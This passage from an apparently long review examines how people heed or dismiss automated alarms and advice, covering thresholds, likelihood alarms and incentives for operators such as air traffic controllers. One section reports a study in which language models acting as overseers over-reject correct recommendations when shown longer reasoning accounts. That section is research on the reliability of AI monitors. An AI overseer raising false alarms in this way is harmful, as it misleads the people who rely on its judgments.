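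The results gave little support to this idea. Students who trusted the system more after training relied more on its green cues (r = 0.31), but they didn't comply more with its red ones. Self-confidence had no detectable relationship with either response. Even the correlation with trust may partly reflect the quality of the systems, since students trusted and relied on the better one more.

Some students also received feedback after every decision in the main part of the experiment. The feedback made them follow the cues more but didn't change their trust ratings, so a trust model would not have predicted the effect.

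The experiment only partly tested Gao and Lee's model, which describes changes over time. The students rated confidence and trust on single five-point scales, and the analysis related those early ratings to their later behaviour, though their ratings could have changed as they worked.

### A poor system that people should have used a little

Wiczorek and Meyer argue that students should have ignored the worse system because their own judgment was more accurate. But the contingent-criterion model implies that even a weaker source is worth using a little if its errors are independent of the person's own. The worse system's cues were right 70% of the time, so the ideal was to shift the criterion by about 0.47 after each kind of cue. Students came close, shifting it by about 0.55 after red cues and 0.35 after green ones.

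If the students had judged the bars as well as before, those shifts would have raised their d′ to about 2.0, by a rough calculation from the averages. Instead, it fell to 1.6, so the size of the shifts can't explain the drop. The students may have looked at the bars less carefully once they had help, or they may have copied the cue on some trials, as the mixture model assumes.

Students using the better system showed the same pattern. With feedback, they shifted their criterion by 1.1 to 1.2, close to the ideal of 1.23, but their d′ was 2.5 instead of about 2.8. Teaching operators how much weight to give an alarm may therefore not be enough if having the alarm also makes them worse at judging the traffic for themselves.

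### How quickly do people find the best response?

A simpler prediction is that people will learn whichever response gives the best results. Schuler tested this in the drone experiment described earlier, in which he estimated that checking was never worthwhile. The 125 students were in five groups, each with a different PPV. They didn't know the PPV in advance but received feedback after each of the 100 trials.

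The next table compares the first 25 trials with the last 25.

| PPV | Best response | Heeded without checking | Dismissed without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Dismiss | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | Dismiss | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | Dismiss | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | Heed | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | Heed | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

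Four of the five groups moved towards the best response. The group with a PPV of 46% increasingly heeded alarms that it should have dismissed. A correct answer was worth at most five points, so heeding an alarm instead of dismissing it lost only about 0.4 points on average, and students had almost nothing to learn from.

Even after 100 trials, most students were far from the best strategy. In the last quarter, 24 of the 125 gave the best response to more than 90% of alarms, up from five in the first quarter. Another 45 still checked more than 90% of alarms. A model that assumes people have already found the best response would therefore have predicted the direction of change in most groups but greatly underestimated checking. If Schuler overestimated the cost of a check, some of these students were closer to the best strategy than they seem.

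As in the control-room experiments, averages can resemble a strategy that few people use. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang ran an earlier version of the experiment with 41 students and an aid with a PPV of 70%. Over the session, the average share of alarms that students heeded without checking rose from 29% to 54%, which they say resembled probability matching. But by the last quarter, 16 students heeded more than 90% of alarms without checking, and 15 heeded fewer than 10% without checking. Some of those 15 may have checked every alarm, because the measure counted only alarms heeded without a check.

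For a rough forecast, a designer could use the average from past experiments instead of a theory. Schuler combined results from earlier dual-task studies and found that the share of alarms people heeded without checking rose with PPV, with a slope of 0.74. If PPV fell from 80% to 60%, this would suggest a drop of about 15 percentage points in that share. When PPV was below roughly 70%, people checked alarms more often than they heeded them without checking. These figures pool tasks that differ greatly in how long a check takes and how much harm a missed problem does, so they are a poor guide for an operator whose checks are unusually quick or whose conflicts are unusually dangerous.

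### What the models leave out about false alarms and plans

The contingent-criterion model best explains why false alarms make people heed fewer alarms, because a lower PPV calls for a stricter criterion after an alarm. But the optimal version doesn't explain why false alarms would also weaken reliance on silence, as they did in the blurred-digit experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler. Researchers can fit a separate criterion to such data afterwards, but they couldn't have predicted that criterion from PPV and NPV.

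A model with a single level of trust has the opposite weakness. It can explain why false alarms make people doubt the detector's silence, but not the separate patterns of checking that Sanchez found. A better model might have separate scores for trust in alarms and trust in silence, with false alarms also slightly lowering trust in silence and misses slightly lowering trust in alarms. None of these studies tested such a model.

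None of the studies covered here tested any of the four kinds of model on whether operators accept automated plans. The participants classified dots, bars, drone images or pairs of aircraft. Even those who looked for conflicts between aircraft couldn't change a route, and they didn't have to find an alternative when they disagreed with the advice.

The accumulation model could naturally be extended by making "accept" and "reject" the two competing answers, with the promised time saving pushing towards acceptance and the alarm pushing against it. If false alarms also made operators distrust the planner, the promised saving should push them less strongly even when the detector was off. Response times could then show a loss of trust in the planner before operators began to reject its routes.

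## Can better or better-explained alarms help operators dismiss the right ones?

Even without better forecasts, designers can change an alarm's threshold and the information it gives operators. The threshold comes first because it determines how many false alarms operators receive.

### The best threshold depends on who responds

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed automated factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms as systems with two detectors, an automated monitor and a person. The monitor checks for problems first. When it raises an alarm, the person can look at the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act. Both work from noisy evidence, and some of the noise affects both.

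Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the automated monitor the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold doesn't give the best combined performance of the person and the monitor. That performance depends heavily on how well the threshold suits the person's way of monitoring, so designers should take the operator's workload into account.

The 1,000-plan example can illustrate this. With L = 100, R = 5 and k = 1, the total loss depends on both the threshold and what happens after an alarm:

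| Conflicts caught | Alarms | Software rejects every flagged plan | Operator checks every alarm | Operator checks 40 alarms and dismisses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34 | 570 | 514 | 514 |
| 95% | 117 | 685 | 312 | 1,423 |
| 99% | 289 | 1,464 | 408 | 1,780 |

If the software acts alone, the strictest of the three thresholds is best. An operator with time to check every alarm does better with the middle one. But if she only has time to check 40 alarms, her loss more than quadruples at the middle threshold and stays the same at the strictest. Even if she rejected the unchecked plans instead of accepting them, the strictest threshold would be slightly better (a loss of 514 compared with 557).

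Wickens and Colcombe similarly conclude from Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alert may outperform a person alone only if the alert's false-alarm rate is fairly low. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people watch for abnormal states with the help of an alarm while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and alarm together became less sensitive as their information overlapped more, and the alarm's benefits didn't always outweigh its drawbacks. The same overlap occurs when a controller's display uses the detector's own forecast.

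One threshold may not suit every operator. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) note that the effect of alerts on people's errors varies with their ability and the difficulty of the task, yet many researchers assume each alerting tool has a single ideal threshold. A detector could use a stricter threshold when a controller is busy, but she might not realise that each alarm was then more likely to be correct.

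### Telling people that the false-alarm rate has changed

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helps to tell people that an automated aid's threshold has changed. Seventy novices looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Its threshold differed between two blocks of 100 images, but in both blocks it was right about 83% of the time and had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.

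| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses, in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| PPV | 87% | 79% |
| NPV | 80% | 88% |

The researchers told one group the false-alarm rate before each block and told the other group nothing. Neither group received feedback on its decisions in these blocks.

When the aid used a looser threshold for reporting mines, the uninformed group also reported them more readily, and its average response criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's criterion hardly changed (1.12 and 1.09). Informed participants also trusted the aid more, but they were no better at distinguishing mines from other objects. Participants overall were worse at this with the looser threshold than when they worked alone later in the session.

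Knocton and colleagues consider the uninformed group's shift undesirable because mines were equally common in both blocks. But compared with a neutral criterion of 0, both groups were very reluctant to report mines, and the shift brought the uninformed group slightly closer to neutral. By a rough estimate from the average criterion and accuracy, participants missed about a third of the mines but reported mines in only a few percent of the images without any. If so, they were already dismissing most of the false alarms, and the announcement could hardly have helped them dismiss more.

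The announcement was also misleading. It gave the false-alarm rates of 12% and 24% as shares of all trials, but they were shares of the trials without a mine, so participants would have expected twice as many false alarms as they got. As printed in the paper, it also paired the higher false-alarm rate with finding fewer mines, although the aid found more at that rate. That may be a printing error.

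### Which figure should operators see?

Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people the PPV instead. Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had already compared different figures in *Not all information is equal*. They expected the share of threats flagged and the share of harmless cases cleared to help least, because people find it very difficult to combine those figures with the base rate.

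Sixty students did a drone task like Schuler's, in which they had to leave a tracking task to check for threats. Each student used both a less reliable detector (d′ = 1.5) and a more reliable one (d′ = 3), and saw one of three kinds of figure throughout. The last two columns show how often students neither checked for a threat nor reported one when the detector was silent.

| Figure shown | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector | Relied on silence, less reliable | Relied on silence, more reliable |
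|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92% | 78% and 97% | 84% | 91% |
| Share of all outputs that were correct | 74% | 90% | 47% | 80% |
| Share of threats flagged and share of harmless cases not flagged | 87% and 69% | 93% and 89% | 38% | 60% |

Students who saw the predictive values relied on silence most. They and the students who saw the overall figure tracked better and earned higher total scores than the third group. The kind of figure students saw made no significant difference to how accurately they detected threats.

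Du and colleagues treat the NPV as the ideal rate of reliance, so at an NPV of 92%, students would check 8% of silences. Like probability matching, this isn't the best policy if students can't tell which silences are wrong. A check at that NPV could gain at most 0.4 points on average, while Schuler estimated that a check in his version of the task lost roughly four tracking points. The students should probably have left every silence unchecked, and those who saw the predictive values came closest to doing so.

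Part of the effect may have come from the size of the numbers. A student who sees 92% for silence may feel safer than one who sees 69%, especially if the second student mistakes her figure for the chance that a silence is correct. But the size of the numbers can't easily explain the results for the more reliable detector, where the group that saw 90% relied on silence 80% of the time and the group that saw 89% did so 60% of the time.

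The figures didn't significantly change how often students heeded alarms without checking. With the less reliable detector, students heeded only 18% to 33% of alarms without checking, whichever figure they saw. Some said the tracking task was boring and they preferred to check. The predictive values therefore helped students stop checking when the detector was silent, but there is no sign that they helped students dismiss false alarms.

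Schuler also found that people who had likelihood information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had none. The advantage may have been small because participants also learned from feedback after every trial. An operator who rejects flagged routes without checking them gets almost no feedback, so an accurate PPV could be more useful to her.

But someone would first have to estimate the figure from simulations or recorded traffic, and update it whenever conflicts became more or less common. Even an accurate figure may not be enough, since Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew that their aid was right 93% of the time and still gave it too little weight.

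### Alarms with more than one level

A single PPV describes the average alarm, but some alarms are based on much stronger evidence than others. Likelihood alarms indicate this difference with two or more levels of warning. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such displays in the 1980s with people who monitored four numbers for a signal while doing a tracking task. They concluded that likelihood displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily require more attention.

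A detector can produce two levels of alarm by using two thresholds. In the 1,000-plan example, it could give a strong alarm for the 34 plans that pass the strictest threshold and a weak alarm for the 83 that pass only the middle one. About 47% of the strong alarms would be true, but only 4% of the weak ones. With L = 100, R = 5 and no time for checks, the operator should heed alarms with a PPV above 5%, which means heeding the strong alarms and dismissing the weak ones.

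The two levels would also help an operator who can check only 40 alarms. If she checked all the strong alarms and six of the weak ones, her loss at the middle threshold would fall from 1,423 to about 499. The detector is no more sensitive than before, but it now shows her how strong the evidence is instead of discarding that information.

According to Du and colleagues, studies of likelihood alarms, including one by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), generally found that people trusted and depended on alerts more when the stated likelihood was higher. Du and colleagues also say their own results support Wiczorek and Manzey's findings, because the detector mainly helped people manage their attention. It improved performance on the task without automated help, not threat detection.

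A baggage-screening experiment gave a less encouraging result. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, with only six graduate students at each reliability level. All the students used both a two-level display ("Danger" and "Safe") and a four-level display that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". Thirty percent of the bags contained a forbidden item.

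With the two-level display, the students' sensitivity rose with the aid's reliability and was always higher than the aid's own. With the four-level display, their sensitivity fell at 90% reliability to a d′ of 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56 and significantly below the same students' result with two levels (p = 0.003). Sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the displays at 70% or 80% reliability.

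Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable aids and simple alarms for very reliable ones. The students' performance gives little support for the first recommendation, because likelihood alarms did not significantly improve it at any level of reliability. The interviews support it better, since students with the 70% aid said they wanted more information even if it slowed them down.

The drop at 90% is odd, because the four-level display contained all the information in the two-level one. A student could have treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". At this reliability, 43% of the bags marked "Warning" contained a forbidden item, so students may have overruled the aid too often when they saw that message. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion. But with six people, one or two unusual results could account for much of the drop.

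Differences between the tasks may also explain why the evidence differs. Zhou's students had nine seconds for each image and nothing else to do, so they didn't need an alarm to direct their attention. A controller handling several aircraft does need that help, and she might gain more from graded alarms. They would only help if she acted on the levels, though, which people don't always do. For example, Caskade's confidence ratings had no detectable effect on whether students accepted its advice.

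### Plans that raise fewer false alarms

Designers can also change the plans so that fewer safe ones look dangerous. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) tried this with simulated robots crossing a screen full of obstacles. The robots failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time, and a human supervisor then had to remove it before the robot hit it. Removing an obstacle lost half as many points as a crash. Supervisors often intervened needlessly because a robot that had detected an obstacle still seemed to turn too late.

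The false alarms here came from the supervisor, not from a conflict detector. The researchers reasoned that each supervisor has a mental "safe set", the positions and headings from which the supervisor believes a robot can still avoid an obstacle. A supervisor who underestimates how sharply robots can turn has too small a safe set and intervenes too early.

To estimate this set, the researchers showed each person robots driving towards an obstacle and recorded where the person intervened. They compared these points with models that assumed different maximum turning rates and chose the best match. The robots then began to turn at the edge of the supervisor's estimated safe set, although they could safely have waited longer. A robot that crossed this edge had probably not detected the obstacle, so the supervisor had a better reason to intervene.

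| When the robots turned | Needless interventions per trial |
|---|---|
| At the true limit of safety | 12.5 |
| At the supervisor's estimated limit | 7.3 |
| As if obstacles were twice as large | 4.7 |

Both kinds of early turning significantly reduced needless interventions, but they didn't differ significantly from each other, so the personal model had no proven advantage over giving every obstacle more room. The analysis covered only 11 people and found no significant difference between the two in trust or preference.

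The designers of a conflict detector know its threshold, so it doesn't have to be inferred from anyone's behaviour. A planner could test each route against the threshold and propose one with more room. This would prevent some false alarms, but the longer routes would use up some of the promised saving. If an operator checks every alarm (k = 1), the extra room is worthwhile only if it reduces the saving by less than one unit for each false alarm it prevents. If the operator instead rejects every flagged plan (R = 5), the reduction can be up to five units.

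The robots' method would be more useful for sound plans that operators reject without an alarm. Caskade's users, for instance, often rejected correct advice to turn left, and a planner could learn to avoid such manoeuvres when another route is nearly as good. McPherson and colleagues didn't test this, and their reasoning assumes that a robot behaves differently when it has missed an obstacle. If a planner and a detector use the same faulty forecast, a dangerous route can look as sound as a safe one.

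### False alarms from a language model

Explanations can also change the number of false alarms when software judges a plan. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five large language models as overseers. Each overseer had to accept or reject another system's recommendation, such as a restaurant that met a customer's requirements for price, food and service. This role was closer to the conflict detector's than to the operator's, and no people judged the same cases.

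The researchers built 19 such tasks, each with a correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement. The overseers always saw the customer review that revealed the error. In some versions, they also saw an account of how the other system had supposedly reached its answer. These accounts ranged from a four-step summary to a detailed one with a claim that the system had double-checked a particular requirement. The researchers also varied whether each review had a label naming the restaurant it described.

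The overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations on average, whatever account they saw. But they also rejected many correct ones, and longer accounts made this worse for three of the five models:

| Overseer | No labels, no account | No labels, fullest account | Labels, no account | Labels, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
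| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less. Without labels, the false-alarm rate rose from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7, but neither trend was statistically significant.

Sensitivity stayed roughly constant across all five models, so the fuller accounts mainly made the overseers require less evidence of an error before rejecting. Without labels, the overseers explained about 60% of their false alarms by saying they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated this explanation but not the effect of the fuller accounts. Many of the remaining false alarms occurred because no review confirmed that a requirement had been met.

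Grading alarms by the overseer's confidence would not help reviewers identify false alarms from every model. Qwen's self-reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's averages were 75.6 and 91.3, so a human reviewer could take a low rating as a sign that the alarm might be false.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also calculated whether a detailed account was worth the extra false alarms. Without labels, it reduced the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, that means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. If both errors are equally harmful, the detailed account is worse, because total errors rise from 202 to 300. It is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

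That ratio depends on half of the recommendations being wrong. If only 2% were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, the account would prevent about 0.3 misses per 1,000 recommendations and add about 206 false alarms, so it would be worth using only if a miss were at least about 735 times as harmful as a false alarm. About one in 20 rejected recommendations would actually be wrong without the account, and about one in 30 with it.

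## How can incentives make it rational to dismiss false alarms?

The rule for accepting, rejecting or checking a flagged plan assumes that the operator bears all the consequences of her decision, but few operators do. A controller who accepts a flagged route may face an investigation if two aircraft lose separation, but if she rejects a sound route, the airline pays for the extra fuel and she may never hear about it.

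### Blame for conflicts but no charge for delay

Suppose an operator bears all of L and none of R. Her average loss is pL if she accepts a flagged plan and zero if she rejects it, so she should reject it whenever p is above zero, even if only one alarm in a thousand is true. She shouldn't check the plan either, because checking takes effort and can't reduce her loss any further. For an organisation with L = 20 and R = 5, rejecting every flagged plan raises the average loss per alarm from 3.2 to 5.

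By the same logic, she should also reject unflagged plans, since about 0.1% of them contain a conflict. Real operators accept most of these plans, partly because finding a replacement takes work. They may also expect less blame for a conflict the detector missed than for one it flagged.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this second kind of blame. The decision-maker suffers an extra penalty if she takes a risk against a cautious recommendation and it turns out badly, like a judge who releases a defendant whom an algorithm had recommended jailing. In the model, the penalty makes her follow the recommendation too often and make too little use of what she knows herself. Her decisions can even be worse than if she had received no recommendation.

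An alarm is this sort of cautious recommendation. In the 1,000-plan example, an operator with L = 20 and R = 5 who would otherwise dismiss the alarm will heed it if she expects an extra penalty of more than about 10.8 for dismissing a true alarm. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving the distorting recommendation less often, or withholding it when the algorithm is unsure. For a detector, that would mean a stricter threshold. Their argument is mathematical and covers algorithmic recommendations in general.

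Some evidence suggests that people blame the human in such cases. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a study in which people rated how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash, and blamed drivers for crashes they couldn't reasonably avoid. But blame can also discourage operators from heeding alarms. At the dairy described earlier, colleagues blamed an operator who had heeded a false one.

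### What charge would correct the imbalance?

An organisation could charge the operator an amount *t* whenever she rejects a sound plan. If she can't check, rejecting a flagged plan then costs her (1 − p)t on average, and she should dismiss the alarm when this is more than pL:

t > pL/(1 − p)

At a PPV of 16.2% and L = 20, the charge t has to exceed about 3.9 for the operator to dismiss the average alarm. If L is 100, the organisation wants her to heed it, so t has to stay below about 19.4. A charge of 10 would produce the right response in both cases.

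However, it would produce the wrong response to some individual alarms if the operator also has evidence of her own. With a charge of t, she should accept any plan whose chance of a conflict is below t/(t + L), while the organisation's limit is R/L. The two limits are equal when:

t = RL/(L − R)

This gives a charge of 6.7 for L = 20 and 5.3 for L = 100. With a charge of 10 and L = 20, she would accept plans with up to a 33% chance of a conflict, although the organisation's limit is 25%.

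The organisation could instead make her bear R for every rejection, or pay her a reward *b* for each false alarm she dismisses.

| Scheme | Her average cost of accepting | Her average cost of rejecting | She should dismiss when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | pL | 0 | Never |
| Charge for rejecting a sound plan | pL | (1 − p)t | t > pL/(1 − p) |
| She bears R | pL | R | R > pL |
| Reward for dismissing a false alarm | pL − (1 − p)b | 0 | b > pL/(1 − p) |

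Charging the operator R gives her the same decision rule as the organisation, so nobody has to know the PPV to set the charge. The minimum reward equals the minimum charge because only the difference between accepting and rejecting matters. But with the reward, she earns money from each false alarm, which gives her a reason not to report a faulty detector. A reward of 4 would also cost 392 units per 1,000 plans if she dismissed all 98 false alarms.

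All three corrections assume that the operator expects to bear the full L. If accidents are rare and nobody investigates lesser conflicts, she may expect to bear much less. Suppose L is 100 but she expects to bear only a quarter of it. She would then dismiss the average alarm at any charge above 4.8, so a charge of 5.3, which would be correct if she bore all of L, would make her accept plans that the organisation wants her to reject. Making her bear all of R would have the same effect. The organisation therefore has to scale the charge to the blame she expects, which is hard to measure.

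### Nobody flies a rejected plan

An organisation that penalises controllers for rejecting sound plans has to decide which rejected plans were sound. It could replay each rejected route against recorded traffic and weather, but the recording shows what happened after the rejection. The controller may then have moved other aircraft, and nobody knows how closely the flight would have followed the rejected route.

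Occasional mistakes in this reconstruction matter little. If it is right 90% of the time, both for sound plans and for plans with conflicts, the minimum charge for L = 20 rises only from 3.9 to 4.2. Basing the reconstruction on the detector's forecast would be much worse, because it would repeat the detector's errors. The charge would have to exceed 39 if the reconstruction recognised only one false alarm in ten and never cleared a real conflict, or if it were perfect but the organisation could afford it for only one rejection in ten.

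Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* that researchers similarly can't observe whether a defendant denied bail would have returned to court if released. They studied professional tennis instead, where the Hawk-Eye camera system records where the ball landed regardless of what the officials call. An air traffic detector has no such record of what would have happened on a route that nobody flew.

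Rewarding correct dismissals partly avoids the problem, since the organisation can see how an accepted plan turns out. But if the controller later turns one of the aircraft, the organisation again can't tell whether the original plan was sound. Charging R for every rejection removes the need to know whether the plan was sound, though the organisation still has to estimate the lost saving. If it uses the planner's predicted saving and the planner tends to overestimate, operators will accept too many plans.

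### A charge doesn't show which alarms are false

Even a perfectly measured charge changes only how much evidence an operator requires. The next table shows how different charges affect the earlier operator, who has L = 20 and d′ = 2 and can't fully check a plan.

| Charge t | True alarms dismissed, out of 19 | False alarms heeded, out of 98 | Organisation's loss on flagged plans |
|---|---|---|---|
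| 0 | 0 | 98 | 585 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 24.7 | 245 |
| 6.7 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 211 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 234 |

A moderate charge saves the organisation a lot, but each increase makes the operator dismiss more true alarms as well as more false ones. If she had no evidence of her own, she would dismiss all 19 true alarms once the charge passed 3.9. If instead her d′ rose to 3 and the charge stayed at 6.7, she would make fewer errors of both kinds, dismissing 1.8 true alarms and heeding 4.6 false ones.

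Tennis officials showed a similar shift in a real job. From 2006, players at some tournaments could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye publicly overturn it. Reversing a mistaken "out" call was more awkward for officials than reversing a mistaken "in" call, because the "out" call had stopped play and the umpire had to decide whether to replay the point. Almog and colleagues compared 109 matches without these reviews to 589 with them. With reviews, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside it.

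Officials apparently avoided the error that now had worse consequences for them and made more of the other kind. Their overall error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with reviews, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tournaments didn't adopt reviews at random, so other differences between tournaments may have contributed to these results. The officials also made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's verdict, so the study concerns later review, not alarms or advice.

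An experiment on advice found a similar result when rejecting the advice took more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Half had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This group rejected fewer figures overall, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

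Typing the correct value is a small version of R, so an organisation that makes operators find the replacement route themselves should expect them to reject fewer sound plans and fewer dangerous ones.

### Making it worthwhile to check

A charge t for rejecting sound plans can also give an operator who bears only L a reason to check whether alarms are true. A perfect check costs her k, while rejecting without checking costs her (1 − p)t on average. With L = 100 and k = 1, checking is worthwhile once t exceeds k/(1 − p), or about 1.2, which is much less than the charge needed to make her dismiss alarms unchecked.

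The charge can also make her check too often. With L = 20, R = 5 and k = 3, the organisation wants her to accept flagged plans without checking. But when a check finds a conflict and she rejects the plan, the organisation bears the cost of the rejection and she doesn't. At a charge of 6.7, a check therefore costs her only 3, compared with 3.2 for accepting, so she would check every alarm. Making her bear R on every rejection removes this distortion.

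The organisation could also pay the operator directly for each check. A payment of k would cover her effort, but the organisation would need to know that she had examined the data and hadn't just opened a window on her screen. An experiment with AI advice suggests that verifying this is a serious problem.

### When Thinking Pays Off

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the effort of making one's own decision. In their model, a rational person follows an AI's advice when:

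AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort/(reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose an operator earns 6 pence for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and deciding for herself takes effort worth 1 penny. She should follow the AI even if it is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is. A bonus equal to her effort divided by her own accuracy removes this bias, so if she is right half the time, the bonus should be 2 pence.

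The researchers tested two bonuses on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to follow the answer or solve the image themselves. The first group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

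The researchers chose the images partly by whether the AI was right, so the rows for images where the AI did better than people come closest to showing how people used right advice, and the rows where people did better come closest to showing how they used wrong advice.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed where the AI did better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
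| Advice followed where people did better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Correct answers where the AI did better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Correct answers where people did better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Correct answers overall | 64% | 63% | 65% |
| Rate of choosing to solve, then giving the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

Both bonuses made people follow advice much less often, and the drop was largest for good advice. This did little harm because many participants chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer. Some said they did this for the bonus. The practice also explains how people could formally follow good advice less often and still answer more of those images correctly.

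The targeted bonus caused less of this gaming and seems to have improved accuracy where people knew better than the AI. But the evidence for better accuracy is weaker than it appears from the reported significance tests. Holstein and colleagues give a t statistic of 5.04 for an overall improvement of only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test would give about 0.5, which is far from significant. The effects on how often people followed advice were more than 1.3 standard deviations, large enough to be significant even with an ordinary test.

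With the targeted bonus, people also reported a higher mental workload and completed fewer images, averaging 23.6 compared with 25.4 without a bonus and 26.9 with the bonus on every image.

The experiment studied advice in general, with no alarms or extra penalty for dangerous mistakes. For a conflict detector, the closest equivalent to the targeted bonus would be to pay controllers for checking alarms of moderate strength. They could collect the money by opening the radar data and then rejecting the route as they had already intended. Paying only for correct decisions would discourage this, but the organisation would again have to judge plans that nobody flew.

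### Does accountability make people check?

Organisations can also hold people accountable without paying them, by making them explain their decisions. The closest evidence on false alarms comes from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on several experiments. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that told them when to respond to events, such as a gauge entering its danger zone. They knew the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Even so, they followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, and only one student followed none.

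Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility followed more false directives (a correlation of 0.66). They reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining their errors to themselves. The correlation still suggests that operators might check directives more if they felt responsible for the result.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried to reduce these errors in 48 people working alone and 48 two-person crews. Those with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six false directives, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to verify every directive. The orders, the word "Verify" on the display and a second crew member made no significant difference. Teaching people about this kind of error reduced the average to 2.59. The students had no money at stake, so the experiment doesn't show whether orders to verify would work better if people were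 penalized for disobeying them.

Experiments that tried to create accountability had mixed results. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people who saw themselves as accountable were less prone to errors caused by trusting an automated aid. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Their later analysis instead linked performance to whether the pilots themselves felt accountable. But pilots who feel accountable may be more careful for other reasons, so this link doesn't show that an organisation can make pilots equally careful by demanding explanations.

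Accountability may help most when the aid is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. The study tested advice about targets, not alarms about plans.

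Money has also had uneven effects on how people use advice. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf had people learn patterns with advice from two AI partners, one more reliable than the other. Money and stress affected decisions about whether to rely on the better partner, but had little or no effect with the worse one. People were also slower when they rejected advice, particularly the better partner's, and slowest when they were under stress and had money at stake. An incentive to question alarms could therefore delay a controller when she has the least time.

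Which decisions the operator has to explain probably matters as much as whether she has to explain any. A supervisor who reviews only accepted plans that led to conflicts gives her another reason to reject every flagged plan. Reviewing a random sample of all her decisions on flagged plans would also hold her accountable for the savings lost by rejecting good plans, although none of these experiments tested that.

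### Who pays for sounding the alarm?

The incentives of whoever sets the alarm's threshold also matter. In *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019) modelled an authority that receives an imperfect signal of a threat and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee can't see the signal, but she knows how accurate it is and how readily the authority orders evacuations, and she decides whether to obey. The study modelled warnings and had no human participants.

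If the authority bears little of the burden of an evacuation, it may order one even when its signal indicates no threat. Each order is then weaker evidence of a threat, so an evacuee who loses a lot by leaving will sometimes stay. More accurate detection can restore obedience because it gives the authority less reason to order an evacuation when the signal indicates no threat. Making orders more burdensome for the authority has the same effect, but Rigos and colleagues call this wasteful.

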